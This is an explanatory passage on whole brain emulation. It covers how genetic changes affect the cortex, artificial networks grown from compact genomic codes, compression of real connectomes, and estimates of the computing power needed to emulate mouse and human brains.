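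At least one electrical difference has a known genetic cause. *LRRC37B*, a gene found only in humans and other great apes, makes a protein that collects at the start of the axon, where a neuron's outgoing signals begin. Mouse neurons that received the gene became harder to excite. In slices of human cortex, neurons with the protein were also harder to excite than those without it.

### One change, many effects

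The experiments with *ARHGAP11B* and HARE5 show that a small genetic change can enlarge a cortex. They also give some support to the idea that the larger cortex works by the same rules as a normal one, since the mice could evidently use it. But the enlargements were modest, and none of the experiments tested whether the neurons computed or learned as before.

Regulators, the genes that control the activity of other genes, are the main reason to think that a small change in DNA may have a large effect on how a brain works. Some regulators affect few genes. The Brighter Side of News' *The secret to being human may be hidden in our DNA* reports that the regulator *ZNF558* is active in early brain cells in humans but not in chimpanzees, and that a repeated stretch of DNA helps determine whether it is active. Its main known effect is on one other gene, which influences mitochondria and the timing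 of development. Other regulators affect many genes. The human version of the regulator *FOXP2* differs from the chimpanzee version by two amino acids in its protein, and when researchers put each version into human cells, 116 genes differed in activity.

*CHD8* has much wider effects. It controls how cells package their DNA, and reducing its activity in human neural progenitors changes the activity of more than 1,700 genes. People with one broken copy often have unusually large heads, and most have autism. Although this mutation isn't a step in human evolution, it shows that one small genetic change can make a brain bigger and also alter how it works in ways that measuring its size wouldn't reveal.

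How much work this makes for an engineer depends on the method. Recording one changed letter takes about 34 bits, 32 for its position in the genome and two for the new letter. An engineer who grows a brain in simulation could edit that letter, and the simulated growth would produce the effects. Converting a working emulation of an adult mouse or chimpanzee brain into a human one would instead require finding those effects by measuring each type of human neuron.

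## Artificial networks grown from compact codes

Nobody can yet simulate a real brain growing from its genome, but researchers can test a simpler version of the idea in artificial neural networks. These programs consist of many simple units, also called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The weights usually start random, and training adjusts them until the network does its task well. Several groups have asked whether a code much shorter than the full list of weights could produce weights that work before any training.

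### Zador's bottleneck

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave the reason for trying to grow artificial networks from compact codes. He thought that most animals don't have time to learn what they can do, while many AI researchers were looking for a learning method powerful enough to explain how young animals manage so well. A colt walks within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a pup raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

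On this view, evolution did most of the learning. Zador describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution adjusts the genome over many generations, and in the inner loop, learning adjusts one animal's connections. The genome has to carry the results of the outer loop as wiring rules.

Zador suggested that this genomic bottleneck may be useful. A straight line through scattered points often predicts the next point better than a wiggly curve through all of them, and a short set of wiring rules might cope better with new situations for the same reason. He noted that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so our genome could have been much larger. This is weak evidence, because most of the lungfish's extra DNA consists of repeats.

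### A small network that generates a large one

Five years later, Zador and his colleagues tested the idea. The first task that Shuvaev and colleagues chose was recognising handwritten digits. Their large network had 784 input neurons (one for each pixel), 800 neurons in the middle and ten outputs, one for each digit. That makes 636,010 adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights. The method goes like this:

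1. Give each neuron a label of ten binary digits. An input neuron's label encodes the position of its pixel, in a numbering system where neighbouring positions differ by a single digit. The middle neurons are simply numbered from 1 to 800.
2. Feed the labels of two neurons into a small network, whose single output is the weight of the connection between them. Doing this for every pair fills in the large network.
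3. Start the large network with random weights and train it briefly on the images.
4. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights. It is too small to memorise them, so it produces only an approximation.
5. Put the approximate weights into the large network and return to step 3.

After 500 rounds, the small network could generate weights that worked fairly well in the large network. The labels loosely resemble the molecular tags on real neurons, which help axons find suitable partners, but Shuvaev and colleagues don't offer the method as a realistic model of development.

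The saving is easiest to see in a single layer. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons connects to each of 1,000 others, which takes a million weights. Ten binary digits are enough to label either group, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the small network has 20 inputs, two middle layers of 30 and 10 units, and one output, its adjustable numbers (including one offset per unit) come to

(20 × 30 + 30) + (30 × 10 + 10) + (10 × 1 + 1) = 951.

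The code is therefore about 1,050 times smaller than the layer. With a million neurons on each side, each label would need 20 digits, and the small network would need 1,551 numbers to generate 10¹² weights.

Such a code can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible layers. At 32 bits per number, it has 2³⁰˒⁴³² possible settings, while a million weights have 2³²˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰. The method works only if that fraction includes a layer useful for the given task, and only experiments can show whether it does.

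The labels don't need to be stored here, because a computer can produce them by counting. Storing a 37-bit label for each of a brain's 10¹¹ neurons would take about 460 gigabytes, far more than the genome holds. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that growth supplies the labels instead. Related cells have similar patterns of gene expression, so a neuron's pattern reflects its family tree, and growing axons can follow the resulting gradients. If each round of cell division added one binary digit, 37 rounds would be enough to give every neuron its own label.

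### How well the networks work before training

Shuvaev and colleagues tested codes of several sizes on images not used in training. The "photographs" in the table are small colour pictures that a nine-layer network had to sort into ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes. Guessing would score 10 per cent on either task.

| Task | Numbers in the large network | Numbers in the code | Compression | Score straight from the code | Score after ordinary training |
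|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the weights for the digit task, the score fell to 10 per cent, so the arrangement of the weights mattered, not just their typical sizes. The researchers also reported good compression on ImageNet and Caltech-256, two larger image collections.

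The method did even better on video games. A network for the shooting game BeamRider had 3.3 million adjustable numbers, and a code 492 times smaller gave it nearly its full trained score from the first game. Scores stayed high up to about 3,500-fold compression, which leaves fewer than a thousand numbers. The network for a simulated cheetah that had to learn to run had just 6,092 numbers, and the code that Shuvaev and colleagues studied most closely was only 4.9 times smaller.

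The simulated cheetah results best support Zador's idea that a bottleneck favours general solutions. With ordinary training, the cheetah often learned to tumble along on its head or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. Cheetahs that started from a code ran normally. Under 50 per cent stronger gravity, they also did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts, much faster than cheetahs that started with a full copy of the trained weights.

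Results with images were mixed. A network that started from a code for digits learned to recognise clothes more slowly than one that started from random weights. But a code for photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, cutting the training from about 20 passes through the images to one. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes with the code and 4.8 with the copied weights. Transferring only the last two layers was harmful overall. The first layers of such networks usually detect simple features such as edges, which are useful for most pictures, while the last layers are specific to the task.

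Even on the original photographs, the code gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster. A species-generic emulation has to learn as a normal animal does, so it would need a code for how synapses change as well as how they start out. Shuvaev and colleagues mention evolving the learning rules together with the wiring as a possible next step.

The compression figures also depend on how oversized the large network was. Programmers can often delete 90 per cent of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. For the digits, a network with no middle layer has only 7,850 adjustable numbers and still scores about 92 per cent after training. Some of the 322-fold compression therefore comes from starting with a network much larger than the task needed. Brains may be oversized in this way too, but nobody knows by how much.

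### Other kinds of code

Dániel Barabási and colleagues took a related approach in *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023). Their weights follow from rules about which molecular tags attract one another, and training changes those rules instead of the individual weights. They reported high accuracy on standard tests with fewer adjustable numbers than usual. For the layer of a million weights, a table of how strongly ten tags attract ten others has 100 entries. If the code must also specify how much of each tag every neuron carries, it needs another 20,000 numbers, a count that grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

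Other codes leave individual connections to chance. In 2021, Christoph Stöckl, Dominik Lang and Wolfgang Maass described networks in which the code sets only the probability that a neuron of one type connects to a neuron of another. They found that well-chosen probabilities were enough to give a network useful abilities without learning. With 20 types on each side, the code would need 400 probabilities to cover the million possible connections in the example. Networks grown from the same code differ from one another, as real worms and flies do, so such a code is closer to what a genome could plausibly contain.

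Two papers from 2026 apply short codes to networks whose activity feeds back on itself, as a brain's does. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built a network from copies of one module of 20 to 80 neurons. One task was to read a stream of 0s and 1s and report whether the last two digits contained an odd number of 1s, and likewise for the last three, the last four and so on. Each extra digit required another module. For sequences of up to 40 digits, the connections between modules of 80 neurons come to about 243,000 weights. The small network that generated those weights needed roughly 3,000 numbers, going by the paper's description.

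With smaller modules, the generated connections also withstood random disturbance better than directly trained connections did. But the code specified only the links between modules. The first module and all the output connections still needed ordinary training, so the network was at most partly innate.

Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, asked whether one code could keep an animal's behavior stable while its brain grew. The simulated animals had to turn with a moving pattern or swim towards a light. One design, loosely based on a fish, grew from 80 to 164 internal neurons, and a more abstract one grew from 20 to 296. A small network computed the weight of the connection between two neurons from their positions and the animal's age. Mutation and selection improved this network, and the animals themselves did not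 learn.

Codes that evolved at only one age generally failed at others, but codes that evolved at three ages often also worked at the ages in between, even though the wiring changed considerably. Working at several ages is a more demanding test than producing a finished network, since a real animal has to survive while its brain develops. However, Fehrman and colleagues specified in advance when each neuron would appear and where it would sit. A real animal's genome has to control that too, so the evolved code left out a large part of the developmental programme.

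### Compressing real connectomes

If a short code can grow a brain, the brain's wiring diagram might compress well. *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity”* infers from the one-gigabyte genome that complete maps of the brain's connections are "likely to be hugely redundant". Researchers have so far found only modest savings when compressing the wiring diagrams of small animals.

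Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2024), in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, compressed the connectomes of worms, flies and two sea animals. Their method saves space by recording how many connections each neuron has, which connections run both ways, and which small circuits of three to five neurons recur. The brain of a fly larva has 2,952 neurons and 110,140 connections, which take about 850,000 bits to list efficiently if one assumes no pattern. The best method saved about 150,000 of those bits, or 18 per cent. The saving was about 11 per cent for the worm's nervous system and 22 per cent for an adult fly's mushroom body, which stores memories of smells. *Network compression with configuration models and the minimum description length* (2022) reports a similar saving for 1,781 fly neurons, with its best model using 15 per cent fewer bits than its simplest.

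In *From Caenorhabditis elegans to the Human Connectome*, Kim and Kaiser (2014) used gzip, a general-purpose compressor, on the worm's connectome and on a map of the fibres between 998 regions of the human brain. Both compressed better than rewired versions with the same number of connections at each point and a similar division into clusters. In the real networks, connections that leave a cluster tend to go to the same few destinations, which makes the networks easier to describe. Kim and Kaiser infer that brains need fewer rules than the rewired networks would. This inference is reasonable, but the human map shows only thick bundles of fibres between regions that each contain millions of neurons.

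The 20 per cent saving and the 322-fold compression of the digit network measure different things. The connectome studies preserve every connection, including those that vary by chance between animals and that no genome has to specify. The code for the digit network only had to produce a network that worked, even if individual weights were wrong.

These compressors also detect only certain kinds of pattern and would find none in the centre column of Rule 30. The wiring may therefore contain far less information than their results suggest.

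A fly larva's wiring doesn't need much compression to fit in its genome. The list of connections takes up about 107 kilobytes, and the genome, at roughly 140 million letters, has room for 35 megabytes. Listing the adult fly's 50 million synapses at 17 bits each would take about 106 megabytes, three times the size of the genome, although many synapses join the same two neurons and wouldn't need separate entries. Compression matters much more in large brains such as those of mammals, but nobody has a complete map of one to compress.

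Grouping neurons into types gives a much larger saving but loses some detail. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* sorts 131,811 neurons of the adult fly into 8,453 types. A table with an entry for every pair of types has about 71 million entries, compared with 17 billion for every pair of neurons. The paper also mentions a successful model of much of the fly's visual system with just 734 adjustable numbers. The modellers took the wiring from the connectome, so the 734 numbers cover only what the wiring doesn't determine.

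*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) describes a test of how much detail a real circuit can lose and still work. A model with a fly's measured wiring performed visual tasks, and the researchers then randomised its connections. Some random versions did better than the fly's wiring, but they needed many more long connections. Versions that kept the fly's total length of wiring and its mix of long and short connections always did slightly worse than the fly's wiring. So a simple statistical rule about distance is enough for most of the performance on these tasks, and the fly's exact pattern adds a little more. This fits the argument for short codes fairly well, though a fly needs its visual system for much more than these tasks.

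### Finding the code and running the network

Short codes were not easy to find in any of these experiments. For the digits, each of the 500 rounds used 10,000 images, or about 83 passes through the whole collection in total, compared with about 20 for ordinary training. For the photographs, Shuvaev and colleagues trained the full-sized network for ten passes in each of 500 rounds, or 5,000 in all, and also had to train the small networks. Fehrman and colleagues needed about 300,000 simulated trials per evolutionary run to find a code for fewer than 300 internal neurons. Some of Hamidi and colleagues' small networks took a long time to make any progress.

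Shuvaev and colleagues also had an advantage that evolution lacks, because their method puts what the large network learns in one round directly into the code for the next. They chose this for speed and point out that real inheritance doesn't pass on what a parent has learned. Their results show that good short codes exist for these tasks, but give little indication of how long natural selection would take to find them. An engineer who hopes to discover a brain's code by training would have to train networks of roughly the brain's size many times.

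A network generated from a code takes as much arithmetic to run as any other network of the same size and type. In the example with a million weights, the small network performs 910 multiplications to produce each weight, or 910 million in all, but it does this only once. After that, each set of signals that passes through the layer takes a million multiplications, one per weight. A computer short of memory could discard the weights and regenerate them for each set of signals, but that would take about 900 times as much arithmetic.

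Some codes allow a shortcut. Suppose, as in the simplest tag-based code, that the weight between two neurons depends only on ten tags that each carries. The computer can then add up the incoming signals for each tag (10,000 multiplications), apply the table of attractions (100), and pass the results to the receiving neurons (10,000). This takes 20,100 multiplications instead of a million and gives exactly the same result.

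Hamidi and colleagues found signs that generated weights may often have this sort of structure, even when nobody designed it in. By combining at most seven simple patterns, they could reconstruct the 6,400 weights connecting two modules of 80 neurons with 90 per cent fidelity. With seven patterns, the block would take 1,120 multiplications instead of 6,400. Weights they trained directly needed more patterns. But a network with slightly wrong weights might fail at its task, and a saving of less than sixfold is small compared with how much the code compresses the weights.

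Such shortcuts may be of limited use in a brain. They rely on each neuron simply adding up its inputs, but dendrites in the human cortex can respond to combinations of inputs in more complicated ways. Learning also breaks up the original pattern of weights, and each weight that no longer fits the pattern needs its own multiplication.

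## Computing power needed to run an emulated brain

Kurzweil used the genome to limit how complicated the brain's design could be, but not to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to run it. His 1999 estimate, one of many that Sandberg and Bostrom list, was 100 billion neurons times 1,000 connections each times 200 calculations per second per connection, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Other estimates range from 10¹² to 10⁴³, mostly because people disagree about which parts of a brain the computer has to keep track of.

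### The 2008 estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom sorted possible emulations into eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum effects inside molecules. For eight of the levels, they estimated the processing needed for a human brain by multiplying the number of items to track, the operations per item at each step, and the steps per second. Five of those levels were:

| What the computer tracks | Items | Operations per item per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
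|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes of single neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Detailed electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| Amounts of each protein | 10¹⁹ amounts | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

A spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends down its axon. A compartment is a short stretch of a neuron that the model treats as having a single voltage.

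The computing power needed grows by 28 orders of magnitude from the top row to the bottom. The number of items accounts for 12 of these, the number of steps per second for 13, and the work per item for three. None of these three factors depends on the length of the genome. If humans had twice as much repetitive DNA, a computer tracking single molecules would still have to track about as many of them and update them just as often.

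Two of the totals seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. The numbers in the spiking row multiply to 10¹⁹. In the electrophysiology row, the 1,000 operations cover a whole millisecond, so they should be multiplied by 1,000 milliseconds rather than 10,000 steps, for a total of 10²¹. These errors matter little in a range of 28 orders of magnitude, but they affect comparisons between neighbouring rows.

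Memory requirements grow much more slowly at first. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8,000 terabytes for spiking neurons and 10,000 for electrophysiology. Their more optimistic forecast was that a million dollars would buy enough processing for the spiking level by 2019, which was far too early. El Capitan, a supercomputer that passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2024, cost about $600 million.

### When finer detail stops mattering

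Software that emulates an old computer tracks the 0s and 1s in its memory but not the currents in its transistors, because the currents affect the result only by making each bit a 0 or a 1. This is an example of scale separation, in which large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details of what happens at a much smaller scale. A turbulent river lacks scale separation because small swirls keep feeding into large ones, so predicting the large ones accurately requires following the small ones too.

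Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation at some level between atoms and whole regions. For example, a model might replace the chemistry inside a synapse with a simple rule for how the synapse's strength changes, or replace individual molecules with concentrations. They accept that if no such level exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible. At their 2007 workshop, most of the experts expected the right level to lie somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolites, the small molecules of cell chemistry. Emulation within that range would take anywhere from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Two participants hoped that cruder models would be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need to track the states and positions of protein complexes.

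The genome is compatible with all of these answers, because a gene is the same length whichever method a programmer uses to simulate its protein. In an ion-channel gene, the part that codes for the protein is typically a few thousand letters long. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulations of every atom in such a channel cover a few microseconds at most, even on powerful hardware, while channels often take milliseconds or longer to open and close. The equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 replace all the channels of one type in a patch of membrane with a few numbers that describe how many are open. Solving them takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond.

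Most of the detail about a neuron's ion channels seems unnecessary for simulating the timing of its spikes. Eugene Izhikevich compared models of single neurons by how many known features of real firing each could reproduce. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations reproduced 19, and his own much simpler model reproduced 21 with only 13 operations per millisecond. The comparison left out dendrites and synapses, so it doesn't show how much models of those could be simplified.

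Another reason for optimism is that synapses are noisy and unreliable, yet a person's memories and character survive this, so an emulation could presumably tolerate errors smaller than the natural noise. This argument works best for random errors, which tend to cancel out. If a simplified model made every synapse of one type 2 per cent too strong, the errors would add up. Small disturbances can also have large effects. In experiments, stimulating a single neuron has influenced an animal's decision about what it felt.

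The practical way to test how much detail an emulation needs is to simulate the same tissue at two levels of detail and compare the results with each other and with recordings. Until researchers have done this for many kinds of tissue and over long periods, the computing power needed for an emulation will remain uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

### Counting the kinds of parts

The genome's content is more useful here than its length, because biologists can recognise and count the genes in certain families. The number of these genes limits how many kinds of parts a brain can have.

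Sandberg and Bostrom used such a count to estimate how many neuromodulators remained undiscovered. Neuromodulators are signalling molecules, such as dopamine, that change how neurons respond to other signals. Many act through G-protein-coupled receptors, proteins in the cell membrane that detect a molecule outside the cell and start a reaction inside. The human genome has about 800 genes for these receptors, and about half of them serve senses such as smell. In 2003, 150 to 200 of the others were "orphans", meaning nobody knew which molecules activated them. Biologists were matching seven or eight a year to their molecules, and at that rate they would have finished in about 20 years and found around 50 new transmitters.

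The total is still about 800, but the matching has gone more slowly than expected, and around a hundred receptors remain orphans. The limit can also miss some signals. In 2008, researchers found that the worm *C. elegans* uses protons as a signal when it defecates, releasing them through a membrane protein that a search for receptors would have missed.

Sandberg and Bostrom cite at least 143 genes in the ion channel family that includes the voltage-gated channels, and 71 for parts of channels that open when a molecule binds to them. Current catalogues list between 300 and 400 channel genes, depending on what counts as a channel. There are more kinds of channels than genes because cells combine the parts in different ways. If a channel has four parts and ten genes can supply each one, there are 715 possible combinations, ignoring order. Real cells can't mix parts so freely, but Sandberg and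 Bostrom still expect at least ten times as many variants as genes.

These counts can put an upper limit on the computing power needed to emulate a brain at the protein level. The table's estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP/s is based on about 1,000 kinds of protein and metabolite in each compartment. Cells modify proteins after making them, and most estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom cite put the number of different human proteins at around 100,000. Tracking all of these in every compartment would take a hundred times as much computing power, or 10²⁸ FLOP/s. This upper limit is rough, because a single protein with ten sites that can each carry a chemical tag has 1,024 possible states. It also applies only if an emulation needs that level of detail, and we can't learn that from counting genes.

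It is less clear whether the number of genes also limits the number of neuron types. Byrnes argued that a small genome limits how many specific innate features a brain can have, and guessed that brains have a few thousand types of neuron, each with its own evolved role. In an online discussion, a virologist who posts as halvorz asked how 20,000 genes could imply that number, and whether Byrnes thought each type needed one or two genes of its own.

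Byrnes didn't think so, because mutations have side effects. Suppose a mutation helps the animal by making Purkinje cells more active, but also upsets the balance of cells in the striatum and makes the auditory cortex too sensitive to a hormone. Other mutations can correct those faults, but they have side effects of their own. Evolution can fix everything at once only if the genome has at least as many independent adjustments as the brain has features that must come out right. Byrnes had also asked why a genome would build a billion cell types by switching 30 genes on or off at random. halvorz replied that animals do something very similar with Dscam1 and other surface proteins that let a neuron recognise its own branches. An emulation wouldn't need these proteins, since a programmer could code each neuron not to connect to itself.

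halvorz also thought that the argument about side effects limits how easily a brain can evolve new features and not how many it can have. Virologists have learned to expect proteins to do many jobs at once, so 20,000 genes might allow far more than 20,000 adjustments. Byrnes conceded that he couldn't confidently rule out tens of thousands of neuron types from the genome alone. He relied more on direct counts of cell types and treated the genome as a check that they were reasonable.

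The fruit fly has about 14,000 genes, fewer than humans, but the cell atlas mentioned earlier sorts its neurons into 8,453 types. Many of those types differ mainly in their wiring, so the total depends on what counts as a type. The total hardly affects how fast the computer must be. If each type needed a kilobyte of settings, 50,000 types would take up 50 megabytes, and the computer would have to update every neuron separately however many types there were. More types would mean more work for the people measuring the settings.

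### Cheaper substitutes for repeated modules

If the cortex consists of one module repeated many times, programmers might be able to replace each copy with code that does the same job with less arithmetic. The roboticist Hans Moravec based an estimate on this kind of replacement. He compared the retina with the computing needed to find edges in a robot's camera images, then scaled the result up to the whole brain and got about 10¹⁴ operations per second.

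Bostrom compared this with a count that treats every neuron separately:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second

Bostrom thought the requirement might be as low as Moravec's figure, because many neurons fire together and seem to duplicate each other's work. He saw no reason why the retina should have more of this redundancy than the cortex. To reach the lower figure, programmers would have to replace each group of about 1,000 neurons with a much simpler unit. Bostrom expected that anyone who knew enough to simulate and connect individual neurons could probably do this too. But he admitted that unless people could build these units without first simulating a whole brain, they would save computing power only after they had already simulated one neuron by neuron.

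Moravec could make his estimate because engineers already knew how to find edges in images. But the retina sends the brain dozens of kinds of signal, including some about movement, so his estimate may be too low even for the retina. Nobody yet knows what a substitute for the cortex would have to compute.

Learning is a further difficulty. Bostrom's figures imply 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, so at 10¹⁴ operations per second the computer could do only one operation on each synapse every five seconds, which is too slow to process them individually. The substitute would have to store the information in the synapses in a much more compact form and still learn as the brain does. That may be possible, but repetition in the starting design is little evidence for it, because the repeated parts become more different as the brain learns.

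Neuroscientists already use simplified substitutes called mean-field models, which replace a population of neurons with equations for its average activity. These can save computing power. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that a detailed model of one region of rat cortex takes about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes, more than 800 times slower than real time. But the review notes that a small network of simple spiking neurons can need about as little computing power as an elaborate mean-field model. A model that tracks only averages would also lose the differences between neurons in the same population, which an individual's memories may depend on.

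Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives also saves arithmetic. The 2008 table is based on updating every connection 1,000 times a second, although an average neuron may fire only about once a second. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, counted spikes instead in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Multiplying 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spike per second and 1 to 100 operations per spike at each synapse gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. These figures are for performing tasks as well as a brain, which is easier than emulating one because the software could work differently.

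Emulations can make this saving too. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula in which neurons are updated 10,000 times a second but synapses only when spikes reach them. With 10¹¹ neurons that each have 10,000 synapses and fire once a second, this requires 10¹⁵ neuron updates and 10¹⁵ synapse updates a second. At ten operations per update, the total is 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a fiftieth of the 10¹⁸ in their table. It happens to equal Kurzweil's figure.

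### The largest simulations so far

Computing power no longer limits the emulation of a fly's brain. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* estimates that simulating a neuron and its synapses takes one to ten million operations per second, so the fly's 140,000 neurons need at most about 10¹² FLOP/s, which a modern laptop can provide. Yet no emulation has a fly's full range of behaviour. A 2024 model at Berkeley used the fly's real wiring and correctly predicted activity during feeding and grooming. But according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the researchers silenced most of the brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model couldn't fly, learn or sing. Eon Systems' 2026 model, which has a simulated body, is about the same size. The obstacle for flies is the lack of data about what each neuron and synapse does.

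The most detailed large simulation of mammal brain tissue is of a mouse's cortex, which the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle ran on the supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost ten million neurons, each divided into many compartments, and 26 billion synapses. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to simulate, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, quote a speed of 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for it. If both figures apply to the same run, each second of cortex took

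7.31 × 10¹⁵ × 32 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Two recent simulations had as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. Schons points out that the team guessed the wiring from a scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. In September 2026, Feng and colleagues described a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. They took the number of neurons in each region and the broad pattern of connections from brain scans, and chose the individual synapses at random. The model's activity roughly resembled that of a resting brain. Its synapses never change, so it can't form memories and is far from a species-generic emulation.

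Feng and colleagues also avoided storing the synapses. Each time a neuron fires, the computer regenerates its connections and their strengths from the same random seed, so a short rule replaces a very long list. In a test on a small part of the system, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22 per cent of the usual amount. Izhikevich had used the same idea in 2005 to simulate 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors, although one second of activity took 50 days. This approach works only because the synapses stay fixed.

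LineShine ran the model at 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the theoretical maximum for the processors it used. Fugaku reached less than 2 per cent, based on the capacity of over 400 × 10¹⁵ operations per second reported by GeekWire (2025). The chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the average message about spikes was 357 bytes long, but the links between machines work best with messages of 4,000 bytes or more. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, processing speed has tripled while the speed of links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold. At those rates, processing becomes about 59,000 times faster over 20 years, and the links about 29 times faster. An estimate in FLOP/s is therefore becoming a worse guide to what a machine can run.

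Judging by arithmetic speed alone, existing hardware could run a simple human-scale brain model. According to the website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), this would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips that xAI built to train AI models, could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s at low precision. However, the models behind the website's estimates leave out neuromodulators, glia and long-term learning. An emulation that could learn like a person would need more, and nobody has worked out how much more.

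### From a mouse to a human

On the view that mammal brains are one design at different sizes, a working mouse emulation would need only more neurons and a bigger computer. Sandberg and Bostrom give the number of synapses in other mammals as a share of the human number: 0.1 per cent for a mouse, 3 per cent for a cat and 14 per cent for a macaque. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of synapses, their figures imply:

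| | Spiking neurons | Detailed electrophysiology |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Cat | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Macaque | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Human | 10¹⁸ | 10²² |

At either level, emulating a human brain takes 1,000 times as much computing power as emulating a mouse brain. More recent estimates give the same ratio. Schons estimates that the simplest kind of model would need about 20 graphics processors for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. The absolute figures are less settled. The website for Zanichelli and colleagues' report gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a mouse, while a chart in the report gives about 10¹⁴.

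Adding detail to a simulation can increase the processing it needs more than enlarging the brain does. In the table, going from spiking neurons to electrophysiology multiplies the processing by 10,000, so a detailed mouse brain needs ten times as much as a simple human brain. With the two slips corrected, the factor is only 100, and the detailed mouse brain needs less than the simple human one. But the table's spiking column also assumes that the computer updates every synapse constantly. If it updates synapses only when spikes arrive, a simple human brain takes 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what the detailed mouse cortex on Fugaku would need to run in real time.

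Scaling up the Fugaku simulation by the number of synapses gives a requirement of 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, since a human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has about 3,800 times as many as that model. Scaling by the number of neurons gives about 2 × 10²¹. Both are close to the corrected figure of 10²¹ for detailed electrophysiology, though a mouse's cortex is only part of its brain and human neurons are larger. The requirement is at least nine times the theoretical speed of Colossus, and meeting it at Fugaku's efficiency would take about 500 such clusters.

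The greatest benefit of emulating a mouse first might therefore be learning which details matter. If a mouse made of simple spiking neurons learned and behaved like a real one, and adding compartments made no difference, a human emulation might need 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s instead of 10²¹. That would reduce the computing power needed by far more than any likely improvement in the software.

This depends on the results carrying over to humans. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* distinguishes scanning a brain, which records its particular connections and their strengths, from learning the rules by which neurons compute and change. A scan of a mouse brain can't replace a scan of a human brain, but many of the rules might be the same in both species.

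The rules would have to start from something a human scan can show. In 2021, for example, researchers found that the size of a synapse in one region of mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. If the same relation holds in humans, researchers could use a scan to estimate the strengths of synapses that nobody has recorded from. If human synapses were weaker than mouse synapses of the same size, an emulation based on the mouse rule would make all of them too strong. Researchers can check the relation in human tissue removed during surgery, but only for the regions that surgeons operate on.

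The mouse model would also need the correct settings. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that different settings can produce the same activity, so a model may match every recording with the wrong ones. Such a model could work for a mouse but fail for a human brain, where the neurons have longer dendrites and unusual electrical properties. Researchers could find some of these errors by stimulating or silencing the same neurons in both real mice and the model, then comparing the results. But the largest recordings cover only about a million neurons at once, or 1 to 2 per cent of a mouse's brain.

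Mice also live for only about two years. Suppose a slightly wrong learning rule made synapses 1 per cent stronger every month. By the end of a mouse's life they would be about 27 per cent too strong, which an experimenter might not notice. After 30 years in a human emulation, they would be about 36 times too strong.

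## Computing power needed to grow a brain from its genome

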